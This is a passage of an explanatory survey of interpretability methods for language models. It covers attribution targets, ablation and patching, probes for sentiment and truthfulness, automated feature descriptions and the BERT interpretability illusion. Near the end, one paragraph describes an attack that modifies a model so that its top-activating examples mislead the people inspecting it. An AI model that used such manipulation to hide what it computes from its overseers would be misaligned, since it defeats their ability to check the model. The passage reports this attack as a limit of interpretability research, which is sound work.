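Attribution scores differ from activation scores. In the sentence about the late parcel, "furious" has an anger score of 4.0, and the average over all eight tokens is 0.6. Suppose a researcher replaces "furious" with a placeholder that scores zero and runs the model again. The scores of "when" and "late" each drop from 0.3 to 0.1, because attention no longer carries anger to them from "furious", and the average falls to 0.05. The attribution to "furious" is the difference between the two averages, 0.55. Of this, 0.50 comes from the vector at "furious" and 0.05 from the later tokens it influenced.

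Removing one token at a time works badly when two words express the same thing, because the model can still use whichever word remains. Most published methods therefore use many altered inputs. Goldberg and colleagues tested nine such methods. LIME, for example, masks random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages a token's contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Integrated gradients adds up the target's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one.

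All nine methods explained the same kind of quantity, the average cosine similarity between the token vectors at one layer and a target vector t:

g(x, t) = (1/n) Σ cos(zᵢ, t)

The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so a token with an extremely long vector doesn't dominate the average.

### A target taken from the text itself

Researchers usually set t to the concept vector v. They build v from many texts or images, so it can also include things that tend to accompany the concept. In one COCO photograph, jars and pans scored high on the map for "person".

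Goldberg and colleagues replaced v with the mean vector of the SuperActivators in the sample at hand:

μ(x) = (1/m) Σ z, summed over the m SuperActivators in x

They selected these tokens with the threshold that had worked best for detection. In the same photograph, the new map concentrated on the labelled person.

The new target contains more than the concept. If v has length 1, μ can be split into two parts:

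μ = (μ·v)v + r

The remainder r holds whatever else the SuperActivators have in common. Patches that show the same person may share a colour or texture, so similarity along r could help trace the person's outline without any better representation of "person". In the parcel sentence, "furious" would be the only SuperActivator, so μ would be its entire vector, including any information that the word is an adjective. One test would be to use r alone as the target. If r located the concept nearly as well as μ, most of the improvement would come from something other than the concept direction.

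### Agreement with human labels

Goldberg and colleagues compared the maps with the human labels. These are the F1 scores for Llama with linear separators:

| Method | COCO, concept vector | COCO, SuperActivators | PERSUADE, concept vector | PERSUADE, SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
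| SHAP IQ | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| GradCAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| CALM | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MFABA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| No attribution method, raw similarity to the target | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The SuperActivator target did better in 14 of the 18 comparisons between attribution methods and tied in the other four, with an average gain of about 3 points on each dataset. Most gains are small compared with their uncertainty. On PERSUADE, the standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.08, and no gain reaches twice its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. The consistent direction of the gains is stronger evidence, although the nine methods were applied to the same samples, so their results are not independent. Across the six main datasets, all models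 and all types of concept vector, the SuperActivator target matched or improved F1 in 96 per cent of cases.

The last row of the table matters more for anyone who only wants to locate a concept. On COCO, the raw scores on the concept vector reached 0.65, higher than any of the nine methods with either target. On GoEmotions with Llama, the raw scores reached 0.52, while the best attribution method reached 0.39. But on PERSUADE, five of the nine methods beat the raw scores when they used the SuperActivator target. Raw similarity to μ located concepts less well than raw similarity to v on both datasets in the table, as we would expect if μ carries a lot of unrelated content.

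The comparison includes only samples that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator. Both targets are tested on the same samples, so the comparison between them is fair. But if 100 essays contain a counterclaim and 70 of them have a SuperActivator, the F1 score describes only those 70. The method has no target for the other 30, which are probably the harder cases. The scores also leave out false alarms. An essay without a counterclaim may have a token above the threshold, and the method would then produce a map of a counterclaim that isn't there.

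### Separate yardsticks for insertion and deletion

A map can match the human labels without identifying the tokens that produce the internal alignment. Goldberg and colleagues therefore also used two measures called insertion and deletion. Insertion adds tokens to a blank input, starting with those that have the highest attribution, and tracks how quickly the target quantity rises. Deletion removes tokens from the full input in the same order and tracks how quickly it falls. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The researchers tested all nine methods this way. The table shows the four that they also tested on the other six datasets:

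| Dataset and method | Insertion, concept vector | Insertion, SuperActivators | Deletion, concept vector | Deletion, SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, LIME | 0.397 | 0.438 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| COCO, SHAP | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| COCO, integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| COCO, MFABA | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| PERSUADE, LIME | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
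| PERSUADE, SHAP | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| PERSUADE, integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| PERSUADE, MFABA | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The SuperActivator target has better figures in every row, and the researchers report the same for the other five methods. But the two targets appear to be measured against different standards. The researchers describe both measures as tracking the target objective, which they define by whichever target the map explains. Each map would then be scored by its alignment with its own target, v or μ.

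This would favour μ, because it comes from the same text. Suppose any two tokens of a 100-token text have a cosine similarity of 0.2 because they share a topic. If the target is the vector of one of these tokens, the tokens' average similarity to it is (1 + 99 × 0.2)/100, or about 0.21. If the target is a direction unrelated to the topic, the average is close to zero. A randomly chosen token would do as well as a SuperActivator here, so a higher insertion score doesn't necessarily mean a better map.

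A fairer test would measure both maps by alignment with v, or by the change in the model's output. It could also include a third target, the mean of an equal number of random tokens from the same text. The F1 comparison doesn't have this problem, because the human labels are the same for both targets.

Both measures also stop at an internal layer, so they can show that certain words raise the anger scores there, but not that anger affects the next word. The experiment in which the researchers removed concept-aligned heads has the same limit, since it measured only the gap between internal scores.

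### How a high score can have no effect

A token's vector can contain a concept that later layers don't use. Suppose a later component multiplies the vector by a matrix W, and the token's score on a concept vector v of length 1 is s. Removing the concept changes the product by −s vW. If vW is zero for every later component, the output stays the same whether s is 4 or 40.

The same token can matter in one layer and not in a later one, even if its score is equally high in both, because the model may already have used the concept by then. Suppose a head in layer 12 copies the anger from "furious" to "late". If a researcher removes the anger from "furious" in layer 20, the copy at "late" remains and the output may not change. Removing it in layer 10 would have prevented the copy.

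In a decoder-only model, changing an earlier token's vector after the last attention block can't affect the next word, because no information can move from that token to the last one after that point. This also limits what we can conclude from finding the layer where a concept is easiest to detect. If that layer is near the end of the network, few attention blocks remain to carry the concept from the token where it was detected to later ones.

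### Ablation and patching at one position

Ablation removes information from the model's vectors and measures how the output changes. To remove only a concept direction v of length 1 from a token's vector, we can use

z′ = z − (z·v − m)v

The token's new score for the concept is m. Setting m to the average score in a reference set is usually safer than setting it to zero, because a score of zero may be quite unusual in vectors that haven't been centred.

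Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another text. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference. If the output doesn't shift, *PatchLens* infers that the information was elsewhere, though this position may also have held it while another position held a copy.

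It is also possible to patch only the concept direction. The new vector is then

z′ = z + (s_source − s)v

where s is the token's own score and s_source is the score at the matching position in the other text. Both texts need the same number of tokens for their positions to match.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the choice of the second text essentially defines the task. If "furious" is replaced with "delighted", the patch tests the difference between anger and joy, whereas replacing it with "informed" tests the difference between anger and a neutral statement. A model could handle these two contrasts quite differently.

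Researchers usually measure the effect as the change in either the probability of the expected next token or the logit difference, which is how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures each attention head's effect by the change in probability, and separately measures how consistently the head encodes a concept across prompt formats.

### Sentiment at the commas

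In an early study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a model can use a concept at tokens that don't express it. They examined small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They learned a sentiment direction from simple artificial film reviews and tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence reviews written by people.

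The main test used only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. The researchers then removed the sentiment direction in every layer, either at all tokens or only at commas.

| Change to the model's vectors | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at all tokens | 71% | 62% |
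| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Entire comma vectors replaced by the average comma vector | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions removed at all tokens | less than 1% | more than 99% |

Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), gives the same accuracies for the first two tests. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy wasn't due to general damage. Replacing the entire comma vectors lowered accuracy about as much as removing only the sentiment direction from them, so sentiment was probably most of what the model needed from the commas for this task.

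Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction ran through the commas. This holds for accuracy, where the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost. For the logit difference, they account for 18 of 71 points, or about a quarter, which is still a lot for tokens with no emotional meaning. Accuracy changes only when the model's classification changes, so a small disturbance can have a large effect on reviews that the model barely classified correctly.

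They also tested the model on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend less to the altered commas. Patching the phrase that states the preference, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas by 37 per cent.

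Punctuation mattered more when the researchers added irrelevant text after the preferences, which ended in full stops in this test. Without added text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. In a long text, someone who looked only at the emotional words could therefore miss more than half of the information the model uses.

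However, the study doesn't show a need to look at low-scoring tokens. The researchers chose the commas because they are punctuation, without regard to their scores. A comma that stores the sentiment of a clause may well score high on the sentiment direction, which would put it in the tail despite its neutral meaning.

The measured effect also depends on how the direction was found. In Pythia-1.4b, one direction was chosen for its effect on the output when patched, and swapping the component along it flipped 53.5 per cent of the verdicts on the Treebank. The figure was 16.8 per cent for a direction from logistic regression, a common type of linear separator, and 17.4 per cent for a difference of means. A concept vector built for detection can therefore understate how much the model uses the concept.

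### Truthfulness at the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked where in a generated answer a probe can best detect an error. They tested four models on ten datasets, letting them answer freely. The "exact answer tokens" are the tokens that, if changed, would make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", they are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers used a language model to find these tokens, and they trained linear probes at several positions.

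This table gives the area under the ROC curve for three of the positions. "Exact answer" here means its last token.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
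| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The exact answer was always best, but its lead over the last token ranged from 2 to 18 points. The signal was already strong at the end of the question, before the model had answered. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The signal then weakened, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end.

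The study may also include an example of information that the model doesn't use. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. For some kinds of question that Mistral often got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points over its usual answers. The vectors therefore held information that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the model's ordinary output didn't reflect it. But the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers and didn't change any vectors, so the result doesn't show how strengthening or weakening the truthfulness signal would have affected the model's answers.

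Later studies also choose positions by their role in the text. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) had GPT-4o locate the key tokens in both questions and answers, with accuracies of 99.92 per cent for the subject, 95.83 per cent for the property asked about and 96.62 per cent for the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises probes that rely on the final full stop. Using such a probe on "Boston is in the US.", for example, assumes that the model has carried the whole truth signal to the full stop. The paper argues that probes need a flexible way to find the informative tokens. The comma experiments make it plausible that punctuation holds some of this signal, but they don't suggest it holds all of it.

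### Comparing the tail with the bulk

To find out whether the model uses a concept mainly at the highest-scoring tokens, a researcher can remove the concept direction from four sets of tokens in turn:

- the tail only
- the bulk only
- a random set of bulk tokens, equal in number to the tail
- all tokens

The test needs a task in which the concept should affect the answer, such as classifying a review. It compares how much the logit difference falls in each altered run. The tail should be fixed in advance from the scores of the unaltered run, as Goldberg and colleagues did when they removed attention heads.

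The random tokens should come from the bulk, because a random draw from the whole text can include tokens from the tail. If 5 of 100 tokens form the tail, about 23 per cent of random sets of five contain at least one of them. The last token needs separate treatment, since the model computes the next word from that token's vector.

These invented results show how the combinations could be read:

| Tail | Bulk | Random | All | Likely reading |
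|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 1% | 75% | The model relies mainly on the tail |
| 5% | 65% | 4% | 75% | The model relies mainly on the bulk |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 75% | Either group can replace the other |
| 70% | 70% | 8% | 75% | The model needs both groups |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% | No sign that the model uses this direction here |

In the third row, without the all-token condition, we would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. In the last row, the model may still use the concept along a direction that v doesn't capture.

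Removing a concept from equal numbers of tokens can change their vectors by different amounts. Removing anger from "furious" shifts its vector by 4.0, while removing it from the other seven tokens in the parcel sentence shifts their vectors by only 1.2 in total. Editing the tail tokens could therefore have a larger effect just because it shifts the vectors further. To control for this, the researcher can shift the same tail tokens by the same distance in random directions.

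The comparison also depends on the layer in which the concept is removed. Removing it from the tail in an early layer also stops attention from copying it to the bulk in later layers, so part of the bulk's contribution would count towards the tail. Repeating the test layer by layer would show where the effect moves from one group to the other. Removing the direction in every layer, as Tigges and colleagues did at the commas, shows the total effect of these positions but not the layers in which the model uses them.

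*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches individual attention heads at chosen positions and uses two controls. The first patches the same number of unrelated heads at the same positions. The second takes the vectors from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular words. For a concept such as anger, a patch from another angry text should still work, but one from a calm text should not. If only texts containing the word "furious" work, the patch probably carries the word more than the concept.

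Results for single tokens can be noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) takes each attention head's output at each token of a model's written reasoning and inserts it after "The answer is" in a prompt without that reasoning. The effects varied with the meaning and grammar of individual tokens, so the researchers averaged them by part of speech. Testing one token position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 300 would take about two and a half hours.

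Averaging can also hide an effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched each position in turn in a model for tables. When the model predicted the label of a single row, patching one of the 265 positions fully restored the prediction, and patching any other did almost nothing. When the model predicted 64 rows at once and the paper averaged the effect over them, no position restored much. Averaging over texts by token number could hide an effect in the same way, because the twelfth token may be an insult in one text and a comma in the next. Researchers should therefore match positions by role, or by whether they belong to the tail, before averaging.

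## Choosing examples to explain what a feature means

Changing a model's vectors can show whether a direction affects the output, but not what the direction stands for. Researchers learn that by reading texts in which the direction is active. One sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 unnamed features, so researchers usually have a language model read the excerpts and describe each feature. This automated interpretation depends heavily on which excerpts the model sees.

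Current practice goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They asked GPT-4 for a short explanation of a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, based on texts in which the neuron was active. According to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Bills and colleagues used the five texts with the highest activations.

### From activations to a description

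*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoder features, using a five-step process.

1. They ran 10 million tokens from a public training corpus through the model and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature, they selected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active.
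3. They put markers around the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the excerpt.
4. They asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for a short description of what the examples had in common.
5. They gave the description to a scorer, another language model, and measured how well it could predict the feature's activity in other excerpts.

The instructions to the describing model include a worked example. Its excerpts contain the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

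The corpus limits what the later steps can find. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent were active at most 200 times. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, these shares fell to 1 and 15 per cent. Excerpt length is another limit. A feature that responds to something 100 tokens earlier will probably get a poor description, because the excerpts given to the describing model leave out the cause.

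How the tokens are marked matters less. Puri and colleagues rescaled activations from 0 to 10 and compared braces around the active words with a list of words and numbers. The list did slightly better. Paulo and colleagues found that leaving out activation strengths lowered the score by about one point on a scale of 100.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature is active only at "furious" in the sentence about the late parcel, and is described as "words that express anger or impatience". Three common scores test this description in different ways.

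- For simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values. If the scorer predicts 10 for both "furious" and "late" and zero elsewhere, the correlation is 0.65. If it predicts activity only at "furious", the correlation is 1, whatever number it gives.
- For detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts without markers and decides which of them activate the feature. A yes for the parcel sentence is correct, even if "late" was the reason for it.
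- For fuzzing, the scorer reads excerpts with marked tokens and decides whether the marks are in the right place. It should accept a mark on "furious" and reject one on "parcel".

Detection and fuzzing scores are the fraction of answers that are correct, so random guessing scores 0.5 when the correct answer is yes for half the examples. Simulation is the oldest of the three methods and the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by simulation, or $18,700 if the simulation scorer has to predict one token at a time.

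The scores measure different things and don't always agree. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. One description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but many texts contain these verbs, so the description didn't help it pick out the texts that activated the feature. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which part of the address was active.

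People also judged how well 81 descriptions fitted excerpts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these judgements, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

However, a fuzzing score can be high because the scorer is too lenient. EleutherAI, where most of these researchers work, reported in an earlier write-up that its scorer recognised almost none of the wrongly marked examples. Each feature was tested on 50 correctly marked excerpts and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a scorer that accepted everything would have been right 71 per cent of the time. EleutherAI therefore averaged the accuracy on the two groups, which gives such a scorer 50 per cent.

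### Five selections for one feature

Take an invented feature that is active in 10,000 excerpts of a corpus. Its strongest activations all concern the Forth Bridge in Scotland.

| Activation | Number of excerpts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 400 | the Forth Bridge |
| 3 to 8 | 3,600 | other bridges |
| 0 to 3 | 6,000 | no clear pattern, though some mention rivers or roads |

The describing model can read 40 excerpts. The next table gives the average number of each kind it would read and a description it might write.

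| Selection | Forth Bridge | Other bridges | Weak | Inactive | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 highest | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The Forth Bridge in Scotland |
| 40 at random from the top 1,000 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 0 | Bridges, often the Forth Bridge |
| 4 from each tenth of the active excerpts | 1.6 | 14.4 | 24 | 0 | Bridges, rivers and roads |
| 40 at random from all active excerpts | 1.6 | 14.4 | 24 | 0 | Places and transport |
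| 20 at random from the top 1,000, plus 20 near misses | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | Bridges, often the Forth Bridge, but not tunnels, ferries or dental bridges |

Puri and colleagues use the second selection and call it MaxAct\*. They rank sentences by their most active token, keep the top 1,000 and draw from these at random, so that a few extreme sentences don't determine the description. All 1,000 still have very strong activations, since they make up only about 0.001 per cent of the corpus. The effect also depends on corpus size. In a corpus ten times as large, our feature would have about 4,000 excerpts on the Forth Bridge, which would fill the entire top 1,000.

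The third and fourth selections have the same average composition because each tenth contains 1,000 excerpts. Drawing equally from every tenth only makes the samples vary less. It leaves out the Forth Bridge in 13 per cent of samples, compared with 20 per cent for a random draw. The two selections' descriptions in the table could easily have been swapped.

To include more strong activations, a researcher can instead divide the activation range into bands of equal width. With ten one-unit bands and four excerpts from each, the model would receive eight excerpts about the Forth Bridge, 20 about other bridges and 12 with weak activations. Its explanation could then cover both bridges in general and the Forth Bridge in particular.

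A near miss is an excerpt that resembles the active ones but doesn't activate the feature. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active at "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Every active excerpt fits the description "the word *stop*", so readers need an inactive one, such as "the bus stop", to see that the description is too broad. Randomly chosen inactive text rarely helps because it seldom contains "stop".

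Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses by looking at features whose directions have a high cosine similarity to the direction of the feature being explained. A text that activates one of these similar features but not the one being explained is a good candidate. EleutherAI tried this for scoring descriptions but treated the results as provisional, because its method didn't fully account for similar features being active together.

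The choice of test excerpts also affects which description appears best. Suppose a scorer applies each description of our feature perfectly. The detection test contains 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth, and 100 inactive ones on other subjects. Using "the Forth Bridge", the scorer identifies only four of the active excerpts on average, for an accuracy of 52 per cent. Using "bridges", it identifies 40, for an accuracy of 70 per cent. If the active test excerpts came only from the 400 strongest, both descriptions would score 100 per cent.

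"The Forth Bridge" may still be the more useful description of what an activation of 9 means, but it would be wrong for an activation of 5. A description is therefore easier to use correctly if it states the range of activations it covers.

### Comparisons on real features

Paulo and colleagues compared selections of examples on more than 500 features. They scored each feature's description on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 that don't. They also used an embedding score. A small model turns the description and the excerpts into vectors, which are used to rank the excerpts by their similarity to the description. The score is the area under the ROC curve for that ranking.

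| Excerpts shown to the describing model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random active excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top-activating examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Baseline with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These scores are medians. In each of the top three rows, the middle half of the features' scores span about 0.2, so the way examples were selected explains little of the variation between features. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, each median has a standard error of just under 0.01, so the four-point gap in fuzzing between quantiles and top examples is probably real, while the two-point gap in detection is less certain. For comparison, showing the model 40 excerpts instead of ten raised the fuzzing score by three points.

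Random and quantile sampling score almost the same, as we would expect from the bridge example. Using the top examples gives the best embedding score, so no method is best on every score in the table.

The differences are largest in individual features. One feature in layer 8 responds to "buffer", "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". From the top examples, the model described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. From a sample of the whole range, it described words for separation and also mentioned the other three words. This raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. A simpler description, "words that begin with *buff*", might have covered all four words. If so, the feature mostly responds to spelling, even though the top examples suggested a concept.

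EleutherAI had found the same tendency in GPT-2. It tried the top 10, 20 or 40 examples, random draws from the top 200, random draws from all active excerpts, and a mixture of the last two. Top examples produced narrow descriptions, while samples from the whole range worked better on weaker activations. EleutherAI also cautioned that scores should rise whenever the excerpts used to write a description resemble those used to test it. Paulo and colleagues tested on equal numbers of excerpts from each tenth, which favours descriptions written from a sample drawn the same way.

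Two comparisons from 2025 use a different test, which Puri and colleagues developed. It includes these three measures:

- Clarity: a language model writes new texts from the description. The measure shows how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than ordinary sentences do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates real sentences for the described concept. The measure shows how reliably the sentences that contain it have higher activations than those that don't.
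- Purity: this uses the same ratings to check whether the sentences with the highest activations are the ones that contain the concept.

Clarity, responsiveness and purity are each scored from 0 to 1. Puri and colleagues compared MaxAct\* descriptions of 1,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with those on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features. MaxAct\* scored 0.57 against Neuronpedia's 0.43 for clarity, 0.78 against 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.69 against 0.60 for purity. Avoiding the most extreme examples may help, but the instructions to the describing model and the preparation of the text also differed.

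Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the output of a feedforward block from its input. They described features using excerpts from the whole range of activations and, separately, excerpts from the top of that range. To cover the whole range, they sorted activations into 20 bins and gave an excerpt less weight the more excerpts its bin contained. As a result, a bin with 1,000 times as many excerpts as another contributes only about twice as many to the sample.

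Here the top examples did better than the wider sample on all three measures in each of the ten layers. On average, they scored 0.60 against 0.40 for clarity, 0.76 against 0.51 for responsiveness and 0.64 against 0.44 for purity. But the top examples came from 2.3 billion tokens, while the wider sample came from 24 million. Golimblevskaia and colleagues still conclude that sampling the whole range shows more faithfully what a feature generally does. Their scores neither support nor refute this, because the two selections used such different amounts of text.

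The test may also favour top examples. For each feature, Puri and colleagues rate 500 real sentences. Fifty come from the strongest activations, and the other 450 come in equal parts from four bands, the highest of which is the top 5 per cent of sentences. If a feature is active in 1 per cent of sentences, only about 22 of the 112 sentences from that band will activate it, so 50 of the roughly 72 active sentences in the test would come from the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues spread their active excerpts evenly, so it isn't surprising that the two tests favour different selections.

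### The case for top examples

Top examples can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a broad sample. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in layer 32 for which a random sample led the describing model to produce a vague description about words near prepositions and articles. That description scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly better than guessing. From the top examples, the model identified the pattern as descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the score rose to 0.89 on both tests. Excerpts with weaker activations had apparently made the pattern harder to identify.

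Descriptions based on top examples are also more concise, and scorers using them are better at rejecting excerpts where the feature is inactive. This makes them useful for understanding what a very strong activation means, or as a first guess to test on other excerpts.

The highest-activating examples also take little storage, because a program can go through the corpus once and keep only each feature's highest activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about 12 gigabytes per layer to store all activations for 24 million tokens. At the same rate, 2.3 billion tokens would need more than a terabyte per layer. Storage is a weaker argument against random sampling, though, because a program can also keep a random sample of fixed size. To keep 40 excerpts, it stores the first 40 active ones and then lets the nth active excerpt replace a randomly chosen stored one with probability 40/n. Every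 active excerpt then has the same chance of ending up in the sample.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The clearest evidence against relying on top examples comes from BERT, an earlier language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and took the final-layer vector of a special token that summarizes each sentence. A "neuron" in this study is one entry of that vector. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences from each corpus with the highest values.

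For neuron 221, the sentences had a clear pattern each time, but not the same one.

| Corpus | The top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | show a character taking out an object |

This was not a special case. Across the four corpora, the researchers counted 2.5 different patterns per neuron on average.

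They also compared neurons with random directions in BERT, where there was no reason to expect a concept. Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a concept along that direction.

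Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so those furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same few clusters. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the clusters furthest along a given direction differ between corpora. Unusual sentences make this worse. In the Quora corpus, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others account for 48 per cent of all top activations. But the illusion persisted even when the researchers removed the furthest 10 per cent.

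Explanations also depend partly on human judgement. One annotator found a pattern for 56 per cent of the directions, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Sampling more widely within one corpus wouldn't have solved the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided all the sentences in each of four corpora into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. In any one corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four. Most links that covered the full range of activations in one corpus therefore failed to hold in the others. Some neurons do have a stable link to certain words, since a steady trend would appear by chance in 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single corpus and in far fewer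 across all four.

It is unclear how far this applies to sparse autoencoder features in newer models, because the study used one vector per sentence, not one per token, and BERT's neurons are nearly always active to some degree. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* includes a related check on an autoencoder with random directions. Descriptions of that autoencoder's features had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for random descriptions and well below the 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. Testing descriptions on new excerpts can therefore catch false patterns that a reader of top examples might accept.

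*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion for two reasons. Each neuron promotes one particular next token, which should make its behaviour more consistent across contexts, and the paper's examples come from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

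A mixed corpus is not enough on its own, because the selected excerpts may still all come from one source. In our bridge example, an encyclopaedia might supply all the excerpts about the Forth Bridge, while the feature might also respond to something else in computer code. A researcher can check for this by counting the sources of the selected excerpts and having the model write a separate description for each source. If the descriptions differ, a single description based on the pooled excerpts would probably cover only the source with the strongest activations.

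### Problems that wider sampling leaves open

Someone can also make a model's top examples misleading on purpose. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues modified an image model so that different images replaced all the original top examples in one layer, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A wider sample would show more of what such a model still responds to. But someone able to change the top examples might also be able to change which examples produce mid-range activations, so wider sampling makes deception harder without ruling it out. The experiment didn't test whether the same manipulation works on language models.

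A more common difficulty is that a feature can have several meanings. Golimblevskaia and colleagues observe that descriptions based on top examples almost always cover only the dominant meaning. Random sampling helps if the other meanings are common, but a meaning that accounts for 1 per cent of active excerpts has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 40. Even then, a single excerpt may not be enough for the describing model to include that meaning in its description. One remedy is to group the excerpts and describe each group separately. Golimblevskaia and colleagues group them by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation.

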